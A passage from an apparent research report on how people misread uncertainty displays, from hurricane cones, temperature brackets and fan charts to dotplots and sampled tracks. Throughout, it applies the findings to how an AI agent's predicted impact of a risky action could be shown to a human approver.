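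Ratings did fall between positions just inside the outline and those just outside it, which Jon and colleagues describe as a weak edge effect. Some of that fall would have occurred without an outline, because the outside positions were also farther from the centre. Jon and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Ash and colleagues, with 501 participants, that suggests a stronger effect. Fear and willingness to take protective action dropped sharply near the edges of a plain warning area.

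The outline also mattered less when the map showed where the danger came from. When Jon and colleagues added a radar image of the storm, students rated the edge nearest the storm as highly as the centre. They also gave high ratings to some places just outside the outline but close to the storm.

A line unrelated to the forecast may not affect how people respond. Sherman-Morris and colleagues showed 1,023 residents of the southeastern United States a tornado approaching two places. Some saw the tornado in the same county as those places, and others saw it the same distance away but across the county border. The border made no difference to how worried people were or how likely they were to act.

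Behaviour in real storms is harder to interpret. Sherman-Morris and colleagues cite a study that found no relationship between being inside a warning area and taking protective action, but the people studied may not have seen the outline. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* examines Oklahomans who made the opposite mistake, believing they had received a warning when they were outside the warning area.

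The tornado and hurricane results may differ partly because researchers asked different questions. On a five-point scale, people can rate a place outside the boundary as less dangerous but not safe. A yes-or-no question about evacuating doesn't capture that belief. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but evacuates only above 30% will answer no, so the 8% evacuation rate outside the cone doesn't mean that people saw almost no risk there.

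Some researchers reject the stronger claim that people see no risk outside the cone. The slides *Hurricane Hazard Perception and Risk Communications* (2022) dispute Broad and colleagues on this point and argue that people judge risk by how close they are to the danger. *Hurricane knowledge and interpretation of forecasted error cone and wind potential graphics* reports that track information changed how people judged the risk from damaging winds, but the cone did not.

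Together, these studies support a moderate containment effect. Most people don't seem to think that the risk vanishes at the edge, but a crisp outline can make them decide more as if it did. The effect appears strongest when people must choose yes or no and the display gives few other clues about where the danger lies. Its size among the general public is still uncertain because the clearest experiments used very few people.

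### An agent's diagram of affected systems

An approval decision is also a yes-or-no choice, and an agent may well show the predicted extent as a shape with a sharp outline. Suppose the agent that wants to delete stale accounts shows a diagram of the company's systems and shades every system with at least a 10% chance of changing. An archive of old support messages with an 11% chance is shaded, while the billing system, with a 9% chance, is not.

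Suppose an action has an 11% chance of damaging the archive, which would cost $5,000, and a 9% chance of damaging billing, which would cost $200,000. The expected losses are $550 and $18,000. If the diagram shades the archive but not billing, an approver who assumes that only shaded systems are dangerous will check the archive and overlook billing, where the expected loss is more than thirty times as large. These figures are invented, but any diagram that shades systems by probability alone can have this problem.

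Small risks outside the shading can also add up. If ten unshaded systems each have an independent 5% chance of changing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will change. A resident deciding whether to leave town can focus on the risk to one place, but an approver has to consider the combined risk because they allow or refuse the whole action and are responsible for everything it changes.

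Judging risk by closeness rather than by the outline works reasonably well on a weather map, but it can fail on a diagram of software. The program that draws the diagram may put billing far from the customer database just to keep the connecting lines from crossing, even though a cascading delete could reach billing in one step. The approver needs to see which systems the deletion can spread to, and distance on the screen may not show that.

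Reading the edge this way can also cause needless refusals. An approver may reject a harmless clean-up because an important system is just inside the shading, even though that system is barely more likely to change than those just outside. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% would shade billing, but also more systems that the deletion probably won't change.

A caption saying that changes may occur outside the shading probably won't be enough. The Florida students had read a similar warning and still put their cut-off at the cone's edge, although the study didn't test how they would have decided without it. The radar results suggest showing where the danger comes from. The account-deletion diagram could show the links through which the deletion can spread, with the chance of a change and the possible damage beside each system, including billing. Nobody in these experiments was approving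 an AI agent's action, so a designer would need to test whether approvers then notice the systems outside the shading.

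## Reading uncertainty as size, severity or fact

The deterministic construal error is reading a display of uncertainty as if it showed a definite quantity, such as a storm's size or an amount of rain. For example, some people take a hurricane cone for the storm itself, growing as it nears the coast. This differs from giving the cone's edge too much weight, which a person can do while still knowing that the cone shows where the storm might go. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call the deterministic construal error perhaps the most serious misreading of such displays. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term a little more loosely, for viewers who ignore the uncertainty in a graphic.

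This error and the containment effect can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who thinks the cone shows the area the storm will cover has good reason to leave a town inside it and stay in a town outside it. Some of the Floridians who told Evans and colleagues that no damage was predicted outside the cone may have made this error, but the survey can't separate them from people who understood the cone and trusted its edge too much. Witt and Clegg's students were less likely to make the error because their instructions explained what the cone showed.

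The two errors need different corrections. Warning that the storm may leave the cone helps a reader who trusts the edge too much. But a reader who thinks the cone is the storm itself may conclude only that the storm could be even bigger than drawn.

### A cone taken for a growing storm

Ruginski and colleagues (2016) tested whether people mistake the cone's widening along the track for a fact about the storm. They showed hurricane forecasts in five ways: a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone shaded by probability, a single track, and an ensemble display of many possible tracks. Participants estimated the damage at a marked location.

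None of the three cones gave any information about damage, but with each of them people expected more damage at the centre of the forecast at a later time than at an earlier one, according to the summary in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017). With the ensemble display, they expected less damage at the later time. Joslyn and Savelli add that people who saw a single track did not expect damage to increase either.

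"Damage" could mean that people expected a bigger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla and colleagues asked about size and wind speed separately. About 180 students in Utah saw forecasts for two past hurricanes, either as cones or as sample tracks, with an oil rig marked on the map. The researchers told them the storm's current size or wind speed and asked them to assume the storm would hit the rig. The students chose the size they expected on arrival from nine circles, or the wind speed from nine gauges. Neither display gave any reason to expect a change in size or wind speed.

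At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised their size estimates by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw tracks. Each circle was 30% larger than the one before, so the difference was about 20% in size. Cone viewers also raised their wind estimates by 0.85 of a gauge step more. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of track viewers.

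Some of the 39% may have guessed. The task may also have encouraged the error, because a student asked to estimate a future size from a picture will look for size in it. But both groups answered the same questions, so this can't easily explain the 31-percentage-point gap between them.

Only 39% of cone viewers agreed with the correct statement, that the widening showed forecasters becoming less certain about the path, compared with 53% of those who saw tracks. Since 70% and 39% add up to more than 100%, at least 9% of cone viewers accepted both statements, so a person can understand that the cone shows uncertainty and still think that the storm is growing. Sample tracks led to a different error in two later experiments, where people overrated the danger to a place that happened to lie on one of the lines.

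### The bracket that looked like a high and a low

The error is easier to measure when a forecast gives exact numbers. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, gave people temperature forecasts with a range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual value. Some participants were shown the range as a bracket. In one example, the bracket runs from 38°F to 44°F, with the best forecast for the daytime high, 41°F (5°C), in the middle. A prominent key explained each number.

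The researchers found the error by accident, when they asked people for the most likely temperature. Some gave the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the nighttime low. In all, 36% misread the bracket this way. Weather websites often show those two temperatures together, so a bracket with a number at each end looked familiar.

This mistake can change a decision. Suppose the forecast for a night's low is 35°F, with an 80% range from 31°F to 39°F. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the temperature drops below freezing is about 17%. Someone who reads 31°F as the forecast will think frost is certain and issue a freeze warning.

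Savelli and Joslyn first suspected that their drawing was causing the error, so they tried features that visualisation experts recommend for showing uncertainty. One version replaced the solid lines with broken ones, and another used a bar with blurred, transparent ends. Neither reduced the error. They also turned the bracket around so that people would read the best forecast first, and put the key inside the forecast so that nobody could overlook it. People still made the error at about the same rate.

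Another version added a line connecting the actual daytime high to the actual nighttime low. This showed the daily swing separately, so readers should have had no reason to look for it in the bracket, but the error persisted. The researchers then removed the end values and printed the best forecast with a plus/minus figure. Some participants still made the mistake, even though they now had to add the margin to the forecast or subtract it to do so.

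When the forecast was given as plain text, 94% of participants correctly identified the numbers meant as the daytime high and the nighttime low. Joslyn and Savelli (2022), in *Corrigendum*, give the correct wording as "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F", which the 2021 article had misprinted as a range that no temperature could satisfy.

The misreading's effect on decisions is less clear. Joslyn and Savelli write that it worsened people's decisions about heat and freeze warnings, but they also report that decisions were equally good overall with the bracket and with the text, and better with either than with a forecast without a range. The harm may have been too small to show up in the averages. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that the advantage of ranges over single numbers extends beyond students to a wide group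 of users and doesn't depend on education. The fairly narrow case against the bracket is that text gave the same benefits with far fewer gross misreadings.

Practice with the bracket also helped, as participants in a follow-up study made the error less often after their first forecast. Having the experimenter read the key aloud beforehand made no difference, so people may need to use such a forecast before they understand it.

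### Colours that misled experts

Professionals also make this error. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study by Wilson and colleagues (2019) in which weather forecasters looked at a map of the chance of more than 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of rain. Stronger colour meant a higher probability, but a third of the forecasters thought it meant more rain. On such a map, a region where drizzle is almost certain gets a stronger colour than one with a 30% chance of a flood.

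Readers of climate outlooks make similar mistakes. In one design for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, orange meant that temperatures would probably be above normal, blue below normal, and grey near normal. When Gerst and colleagues (2020) asked specialists in emergency management, farming, water and energy to explain the graphic, almost half read the grey area as a statement of fact that temperatures would be normal. In the rainfall outlooks studied by Pagano and colleagues (2001), a deeper colour meant a higher probability that a period would be wetter or drier than usual, but most emergency managers and water specialists thought it meant extremely high rainfall.

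These readers knew a lot about weather and its consequences, but their experience may have misled them. Weather maps commonly use stronger colour for more of something, such as heat or rain. Public risk scales also often combine likelihood and severity in one colour, so the colour doesn't show which of the two is high.

A misreading doesn't always change the decision. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) describes maps with contour lines around areas where pollution might be worse than estimated. Some users thought the lines showed how the pollution would spread over time, but they made much the same decisions as users who read the lines correctly, because both readings suggested caution. Users also often answered fastest and seemed most decisive with the contour maps, so an approver's speed and confidence are poor evidence that they understand a display.

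### Why readers settle on one outcome

Joslyn and Savelli suspect that the cause is a general mental shortcut. To understand a probability forecast, a person has to keep several outcomes in mind, along with the chance of each. Thinking of one definite outcome is easier, and the person usually has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. Psychologists call replacing a hard question with an easier one attribute substitution. It happens before the person is aware of any alternative, which would explain why a key helps so little, since people who think they already know what a picture means have no reason to read the key.

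Some of the evidence fits this well. People make the same error with temperatures, storm tracks and rainfall maps, and experts make it too. They also make it when there is no picture. In a German survey by Fleischhut and colleagues (2020), most respondents who were given a forecast with a 30% chance of rain chose one of two wrong explanations, that it would rain in 30% of the area or that it would rain for 30% of the time. They read a chance of rain as a definite area or duration.

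Saving effort explains the plus/minus version less well. Participants could have answered 41°F, the only temperature shown, but some did arithmetic to reach the wrong number. *Decision making with visualizations* reports another explanation, that the bars matched a pattern people already had in memory for high and low temperatures. That would explain why they looked for two numbers. It is harder to reconcile with the results for the connecting line, though, since people who expected a high and a low could see both there and still misread the bracket.

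Both explanations may be partly right. The shortcut may make people want a definite reading, which they then draw from memory. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving some readers a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. If the error comes from limited mental capacity, those readers should make it more often.

The corrections that worked each ruled out a particular wrong reading in words. Boone and colleagues (2018) told people that the width of the hurricane cone "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm", and fewer of them thought that it did. Joslyn and colleagues (2009) reduced misreadings of rain forecasts by stating both possibilities, for example a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. It is hard to mistake the 30% for an area where it will rain when it is labelled as the chance of no rain. The key to the bracket gave only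 the right reading, and the connecting line was meant to rule out the wrong one without words. This pattern comes from a few studies that used different displays, so it may not hold generally.

### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

Leaving the uncertainty out of a forecast doesn't avoid the problem, because people then have to estimate it themselves. In late February 1997, the National Weather Service published two figures for the Red River's crest, its highest level: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with normal amounts. In April the river flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, on the opposite bank, causing $3.6 billion in losses. *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of the agency's review of the disaster, gives the actual crest at East Grand Forks as 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the higher figure.

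The forecasts included no numerical measure of uncertainty, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). People therefore interpreted the numbers in very different ways, which the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* describes from interviews after the flood. Some took the forecast crest for a maximum, some thought it was certain, and others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. Many took 47.5 and 49 feet for the lowest and highest possible crests. Mistaking two separate scenarios for a range in this way is almost the reverse of the bracket error.

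Between 1980 and 1997, the river had reached or passed the higher figure in six of the twelve years with such an outlook, so 49 feet was close to a median. City officials added three feet to allow for error and prepared for a crest of 52. But the National Research Council notes that past forecasts there had been off by about 10%, or five feet. If the possible crests followed a bell curve centered on 49 feet with a standard deviation of five, there was a 27% chance that the river would rise above 52 feet and a 14% chance that it would go as high as it did.

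Repetition made the number seem more certain than it was. The National Weather Service's daily log of the flood shows repeated outlooks of 49 feet from 27 February to 13 April. That figure assumed normal rain and snow, but a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought more. The forecasters then dropped the words "with normal precipitation" but kept the number while they spent about a week working out how much snow had fallen. Residents could easily conclude that the blizzard had made no difference.

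The number also reassured people because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and the city had survived that flood. Forecasters had expected a record figure to alarm people. Starting on 14 April, they raised the forecast from 50 feet to 54 in less than five days, and crews kept adding another foot to the levees until it was too late to move their resources elsewhere. Levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet.

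A stated margin of five feet might have persuaded officials to give up some streets early and protect the rest, as the city of Fargo did. But some of the people interviewed said they would like a range and would use only its highest value. If the Weather Service had published a range of 44 to 54 feet, officials might have built to exactly 54, and the river would still have gone over the top.

### A wide "affected area"

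Suppose the agent that wants to delete stale accounts shows a diagram with twelve systems shaded as the "affected area". The diagram would look the same in two different cases. In the first, the agent has traced every link in the database and found that the deletion will remove records from all twelve systems. In the second, it couldn't read the links and expects one of the twelve to lose records, but doesn't know which. If each damaged system costs $10,000 to repair, the expected cost is $120,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

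If all twelve systems will lose records, the approver should refuse the request or ask for a narrower one. If the agent doesn't know which system is at risk, a dry run could identify it. An approver who reads a large shaded area as a large amount of harm will refuse both requests, while one who has learned that large areas usually mean the agent is unsure may allow both.

The width of a range can mislead in the same way. Before a dry run, the agent might predict between 200 and 9,000 deletions, with a best guess of 1,200. The dry run then finds exactly 8,500. The uncertainty has almost disappeared, but the action is far more destructive than the best guess suggested. An approver who compares only the widths will think the action has become safer.

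Colour can also mislead engineers, who are used to dashboards on which red means something has broken. If the diagram uses a deeper red for a higher probability, a log file with a 95% chance of a harmless change will look like an emergency, while the billing system, with a 3% chance of losing its records, will be pale pink. If the agent uses red for the amount of damage instead, the approver can't tell from the colour how likely the damage is. Joslyn and Savelli suggest keeping uncertainty and other quantities apart in graphics, although they say this needs more research. On the agent's screen, that could mean separate labels for systems that will change, those that may change and those the agent could not check.

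Approvers can misread even a bare range. Many database tools show "1,000–1,500" above a list to give the positions of the rows on the screen, so an approver could take "accounts 1,000–1,500" for the particular accounts the agent has selected. The bracket study suggests a full sentence instead: "There is an 88% chance that this request will delete between 1,000 and 1,500 accounts." (The 88% is the share of all runs that fall within the range.) The screen could then give the other 12%, including the 2% chance that the deletion spreads to 40,000 records of live customers. Seeing the 40,000 would make it harder for an approver to mistake 1,500 for the maximum.

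If the approver postpones a request and the agent repeats it every morning for ten days with the same estimate of 1,200 accounts, the number will start to seem well established. The agent may have recalculated it each day, or calculated it only once, before engineers linked three more tables to the customer accounts. The approver can tell which only if the screen shows when the agent last calculated the estimate and what has changed in the database since.

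## Probability bands, fading shades and sampled outcomes

Designers have tried three replacements for a single hard edge. Nested bands draw several edges at different probabilities, fading shades lighten the colour gradually, and sampled outcomes show individual possibilities, such as separate storm tracks. Each method prevents different misreadings, but any of them can make a rare disaster easy to miss.

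### How the Bank of England draws a fan chart

From 1993 to 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a line inside a single blue band. The band extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. Inflation should have landed inside it just over half of the time, or 57.5% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. Britton, Fisher and Whitley, in *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article in the Bank's journal, report that readers often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower bounds on inflation.

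The Bank switched to a fan chart in February 1996. To draw one, its staff needed three numbers for each future quarter: the most likely inflation rate, the amount of uncertainty, and the balance of risks, or how far the forecast leans towards higher or lower inflation. These numbers define a curve made of two half bell curves joined at the most likely value, and one half can be wider than the other.

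Staff then chose two points at equal heights on the curve, one on each side of the peak, with 10% of the probability between them. The range between these points became the central band, shaded the deepest red. For each further 10%, they added a pair of paler bands, one on either side, stopping at 90%. The remaining 10% lay in the white space around the fan. A fan that covered all of the probability would have no outer edge, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero.

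The account-deletion forecast suits this method because its 90% range is uneven, extending 200 below the best guess of 1,200 and 300 above it. With three levels, the central 30% band would run from about 1,150 to 1,270 accounts, the 60% band from 1,100 to 1,350, and the 90% band from 1,000 to 1,500. Unlike the plain range, these bands would show an approver that a total near 1,200 is much more likely than one near 1,450. The curve is one and a half times as wide above 1,200 as below it, and 60% of the probability lies above, so 6% of ordinary runs would exceed 1,500 and 4% would fall below 1,000.

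None of these bands includes the 2% chance of deleting 40,000 live customers' records. Britton and colleagues say the Bank could use a curve with two humps if two quite different outcomes were almost equally likely, and that the drawing rule might then have to change. For the account deletion, the second hump is certain to appear only if the agent draws more than 98% of the probability. At 99%, the equal-height rule would produce a separate patch near 40,000, which is clearer than one band stretching there from 1,000.

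Drawing more bands doesn't stop people from mistaking the outermost edge for the limit of what can happen. Two years after the fan chart appeared, Britton and colleagues still had to correct the belief that it covered every possible outcome.

### Bernanke's advice and the charts of 2026

In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended eliminating the fan charts. Most of the journalists and financial-market participants he interviewed saw little value in them, and the media rarely showed them. The interviews are good evidence that few people used the charts, but they don't show whether readers of the charts understood them.

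Much of Bernanke's criticism concerns the numbers behind the bands. The Bank started from its past forecast errors, which he calls a defensible first step, although those errors don't reflect later changes in the economy. The committee that sets interest rates then widened, narrowed or tilted the fan by judgement, with little or no data to support this. He writes that these changes "convey a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment without working out how a change in one should affect the others. Working this out properly would take hundreds of simulations.

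The slides *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the inflation fans were fairly well calibrated and the growth fans less so. They also suggest that statistical models did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes, which matter most to someone worried about a disaster.

The Bank of England has followed only part of Bernanke's advice. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still contains fan charts, now with 30%, 60% and 90% levels. Their width comes only from past errors, and the committee no longer tilts them to express its view of the risks. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the central line used to represent the committee's best collective judgement and is now a staff proposal that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline.

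A fan based on past errors is easier to check, but it doesn't widen when the outlook becomes unusually uncertain. The hurricane cone has the same weakness, since every storm in a season gets the same circles. The Bank also leaves out its errors during the pandemic because that period was exceptional. Its 90% figure therefore applies only if there is no similar shock, much as the range of 1,000 to 1,500 covers only the runs in which nothing goes wrong.

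Alongside its fan charts, the November report sets out two scenarios. In the central projection, inflation is 4.0% at the end of 2027. In the scenarios, it is 5.5% if energy prices rise sharply again and stay high, and 3.6% if demand weakens. A scenario explains how an outcome would come about, which a band can't do. But a report can include only a few scenarios, and in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (2025) the Bank of England accepts that they can't cover the full range of possible outcomes.

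The Bank of England has sometimes relied on scenarios alone. Taylor recalls in *Central reservations* that in May 2020, shortly after the pandemic began, the Bank replaced both its central projection and its fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario". The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios to illustrate a range of outcomes, because the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices so hard to predict.

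An approver could use both a scenario and a probability. For the account deletion, a scenario could explain in one sentence how the effects of removing a reseller's parent account would spread to live customers. The agent would still have to give the 2% probability, because a vivid story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is.

### Shades that fade out

A gradient plot shows probability by transparency. The colour is solid near the average and fades with distance. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compared gradient plots with bar charts with error bars, in experiments with people recruited online. It also tested violin plots, which show probability by the width of a shape.

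With ordinary bars, participants showed the within-the-bar bias and tended to sort values as either inside or outside the margin of error. With gradient and violin plots, their judgements were closer to what the statistics supported. Correll and Gleicher recommended both plots in place of error bars when people must draw conclusions from uncertain data.

The improvement may come from the gradient plot's symmetry rather than its fading. A gradient plot looks the same above and below the average, whereas a solid bar fills only one side. Violin plots, which are also symmetrical but have a crisp outline, helped too. The phone-map study by McKenzie and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of fading the edge, because its crisp and faded circles were both symmetrical.

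Fading a shape doesn't correct mistakes about what it represents. People misread the blurred temperature bar and the shaded hurricane cone much as they misread the versions with crisp edges.

The designer also has to decide how quickly the colour should fade, and two reasonable rules give quite different pictures. One sets the opacity by the height of the bell curve, and the other by the chance of an outcome at least that far from the middle. At two standard deviations, the colour has 14% of its full strength under the first rule and 5% under the second. If a reader can't tell anything below 5% from the background, the shading seems to end at about 2.4 standard deviations under the first rule and 2.0 under the second. The position of this apparent edge depends on the rule, the screen and the reader's eyesight.

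Shading by the height of the curve hides rare outcomes most. If the disastrous deletions would range from 30,000 to 50,000 records, the 2% is spread over 20,000 possible totals, while most of the other 98% falls within a few hundred totals. The shading for the disaster would be more than 2,000 times fainter than for the most likely total. No screen could show that difference, so the approver would see nothing near 40,000.

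### Outcomes a reader can count

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as stacked dots that each represent an equally likely outcome. For a 50-dot plot, a program divides the forecast into 50 parts, each with a 2% chance, and places a dot at the middle of each part. Dots that land close together form a stack, so the tallest stacks mark the most likely values. To find the chance of exceeding a value, a reader counts the dots above it and doubles the count to get a percentage.

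*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested these plots on people deciding when to catch a bus. People who go to the stop too late may miss the bus, and those who go too early waste time waiting. If five of the fifty dots lie before 8:10, a person who arrives at 8:10 has a 10% chance of having missed the bus. The researchers rewarded good decisions, so they could compare each person's choices with the best possible ones.

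People who saw a bus arrival forecast drawn as 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people whose forecast showed no uncertainty. Their choices also varied less from one decision to the next. A curve showing the chance that the bus would arrive by any given time worked nearly as well.

Written probabilities did worse, and the results depended on which probability the sentence gave. This is probably because a sentence gives one point in the forecast, while a reader can use dots to find the probability that matters for their decision. A traveller might accept a 20% chance of missing the bus when going shopping, but only 2% when catching a flight.

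The experiment is unusually relevant to approval because it measured decisions instead of asking people to read off numbers. But people without uncertainty information already got about 92% of the best payoff, which left little room for improvement. Missing a bus is also a common, limited loss, and doing well on average with such losses doesn't show that people would respond properly to one dot at 40,000.

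A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one outcome that the forecast allows. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that people judged the relationship between two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with these animations than with error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, the three displays worked about equally well.

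Separate ranges make quantities hard to compare because they don't show which outcomes occur together. Suppose the agent offers two versions of the clean-up. The first will delete 1,000 to 1,500 accounts. The second spares one small group, so it will always delete 100 fewer, or 900 to 1,400. The ranges overlap so much that the choice seems to make little difference. In an animation that shows both totals in each frame, the second total is always lower.

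Watching takes time, however. If each frame lasts 0.4 seconds, an approver who decides after five seconds has seen about twelve outcomes. If a disaster has a 2% probability, there is a 78% chance that none of the twelve includes it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the approver would need to watch 149 frames, which takes about a minute.

### Still and moving storm tracks

The moving squares led Witt and Clegg's students to evacuate more towns beyond the cone's edge. This could have been because the squares showed individual paths instead of a region, or because they moved. Witt and Clegg separated these explanations in a third experiment, with 39 students, by comparing the 18 moving squares with 18 still lines along the same kinds of paths.

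The students made very similar decisions with still lines and moving squares. The researchers measured each town's distance from the middle of the forecast in six numbered zones, with the cone's edge at zone 3 and no tracks in zone 6. With still lines, students were as likely to evacuate a town as not at 4.30 for narrow forecasts, 4.07 for medium and 3.80 for wide. With moving squares, the figures were 4.20, 3.95 and 3.66. In the earlier comparison, they were 3.30 for the cone and 4.48 for the moving squares, a gap about ten times as large.

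Witt and Clegg added more students to their original sample to tell a small difference from none. The results still don't rule out an effect of motion on towns beyond the cone's edge. If the students evacuated about 40% of those towns, motion could have changed that by up to roughly eight percentage points. But the cone and the moving squares differed by 31 points, so most of the benefit must come from showing separate paths. A still picture is also easier to print, and an approver can study it without waiting for an animation to repeat.

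Motion may have advantages that this experiment didn't measure. Witt and Clegg suggest it could show when a storm might arrive, or that some possible storms move faster than others. An animation of an agent's action could similarly show a cascade deleting the customer records first and the invoices later, but none of these experiments tested anything like this.

Individual tracks can also show severity. In a fourth experiment, 17 students saw red squares for severe storms and orange for moderate ones. They evacuated towns near red tracks more often, and towns near orange tracks less often, than towns near plain black ones. The instructions explained the colours, whereas the forecasters who misread a rainfall map may not have had such an explanation.

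The students responded to more than severity, since they evacuated fewer towns as distance from the middle increased. But that decline was slower for red tracks than for black ones, and with red tracks the spread of the forecast made no significant difference to their decisions. The experiment didn't specify costs for the two kinds of storm, so we can't tell whether the students gave severity the right weight or neglected probability because of it.

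In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023) again found that people saw more risk beyond the cone's boundary when animated icons replaced the cone. People's judgements also depended on how densely the icons were packed and whether they formed one group or two.

A cone works poorly when the likely outcomes fall into two separate groups. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, many forecast tracks ran up either the east coast or the west coast, but the cone could not show that these routes were likelier than others. A deletion that will remove either about 1,200 accounts or about 40,000 records poses the same problem. Showing individual outcomes makes the gap between the groups visible, provided that the sample contains both.

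Witt and Clegg point out that more concern outside the cone could also bring extra evacuations, crowded roads and, after several storms that miss, more complaints about false alarms. Other comparisons have been less favourable to sampled tracks. Cox and colleagues (2013) showed people overlapping tracks that gradually faded away, but their estimates of where the storm would go were not consistently better than with the cone. People also seem unfamiliar with sampled tracks. In a study by Bica and colleagues (2019), which Witt and Clegg cite, static tracks made up only 3% of people's choices when sharing hurricane information on social media.

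### A line that happens to cross a site

A sample contains only some of the possible outcomes, and readers can give too much weight to the ones they are shown. Padilla and colleagues tested this by showing 43 students in Utah a set of possible hurricane tracks and two oil rigs about 100 km apart. The students chose which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast, where the tracks were densest, but the other rig was sometimes the one that lay exactly on a track.

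When the nearer rig was on a track, students chose it almost every time. When the farther rig was on a track instead, the share of correct choices fell to an estimated 64% in a statistical model and 56% (384 of 688) in the raw counts.

Padilla and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 35 other students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal. With those answers excluded, the model's estimate of the share of correct answers again started near 100%, and it fell to 55% when a track crossed the farther rig. The raw share in that case was lower, at 43% (182 of 420). If "equal damage" counts as a wrong answer, the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 33%.

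These students knew little about hurricanes, and the brief instructions did not warn them that the tracks were only a sample. A warning might have reduced the error, but the error was large, and it occurred with the same kind of display that had made people less likely to think a storm was growing. Padilla and colleagues recommend sampled tracks for judging overall patterns or areas, and advise against them for decisions about a single place.

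An approver often needs to know whether an action will affect one particular system, such as whether a deletion will reach billing. Suppose the chance is 5% and the screen shows 20 random outcomes. There is a 36% chance that the deletion reaches billing in none of them, a 38% chance that it does in exactly one, and a 26% chance that it does in two or more. The same forecast could therefore make billing look perfectly safe or make the risk look like 10% or higher, depending on which outcomes are drawn.

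Witt and Clegg didn't record which towns lay on a track, so they couldn't say whether moving squares cause the same bias as lines. They suggest remedies for the bias, such as drawing a fresh sample each time the animation repeats, adding more tracks or making each one wider. Fresh samples seem sensible, because no single line would stay on the screen long enough to look like the official forecast. But two approvers reviewing the same request would see different pictures, which could be awkward if they later disagreed about what the agent had shown them.

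### When the sample leaves out the disaster

Random samples are least reliable for showing rare disasters, the outcomes an approver most needs to know about. If each sampled outcome has a 2% chance of being a disaster, the chance that 20 independent samples include none is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About two in three approvers shown 20 samples each would therefore see no disaster, even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

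Adding more samples helps slowly:

| Random outcomes shown | None includes an event with a 5% chance | None includes an event with a 2% chance | None includes an event with a 0.5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 61% |
| 150 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 47% |

A screen with 150 storm outlines or 150 versions of a system diagram would be too crowded to read. Padilla and colleagues warn that tracks drawn too close together become hard to tell apart.

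The approvers who do see the disaster are also misled, because one bad outcome among 20 looks like a 5% chance, two and a half times the true 2%. A set of 20 samples can only show multiples of 5%. Forcing one disaster into every set would ensure that every approver sees it, but the risk would always look like 5%.

Quantile dotplots don't depend on random draws, because their dots sit at fixed points in the forecast, but the number of dots matters. In a 20-dot plot of the account deletion, the highest dot stands for the top 5% of outcomes and sits at their midpoint, with 2.5% of outcomes above it. The disasters make up only the top 2%, so the plot always omits them. In a 50-dot plot, the highest dot stands for that top 2% and falls near 40,000. The version that did so well in the bus study also had 50 dots, though participants in that study did not have to notice a disaster.

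That last dot makes the chart hard to scale. If the axis runs from zero to 40,000, the range from 1,000 to 1,500 takes up about 1% of its width, and the other 49 dots look like a single column. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the number, would spread them out but make 40,000 look much closer to 1,200 than it is. The simplest solution is to plot the ordinary outcomes on their own scale and put the disaster beside them, after a clear gap, as one labelled dot of the same size.

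Even 50 dots are too few for rarer events. The plot would need more than 100 dots to include a disaster with a 0.5% chance. Quantile dots also require outcomes that can be ranked from low to high, such as the number of deleted accounts. Storm tracks and combinations of damaged systems can't be ranked this way. For those, a designer can choose representative examples instead of random ones, though a set chosen to look typical will usually leave out unusual cases.

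### Matching the display to the question

A 50-dot quantile plot is the best-supported display for the question "How many accounts will this delete?", because people made good decisions with one and can count dots to find the chance of exceeding any number they care about. Nested bands are a compact alternative for a figure that approvers check often, such as minutes of downtime. The bands should be labeled with their coverage and based on the agent's record of past errors, which anyone can check, rather than on unexplainable adjustments.

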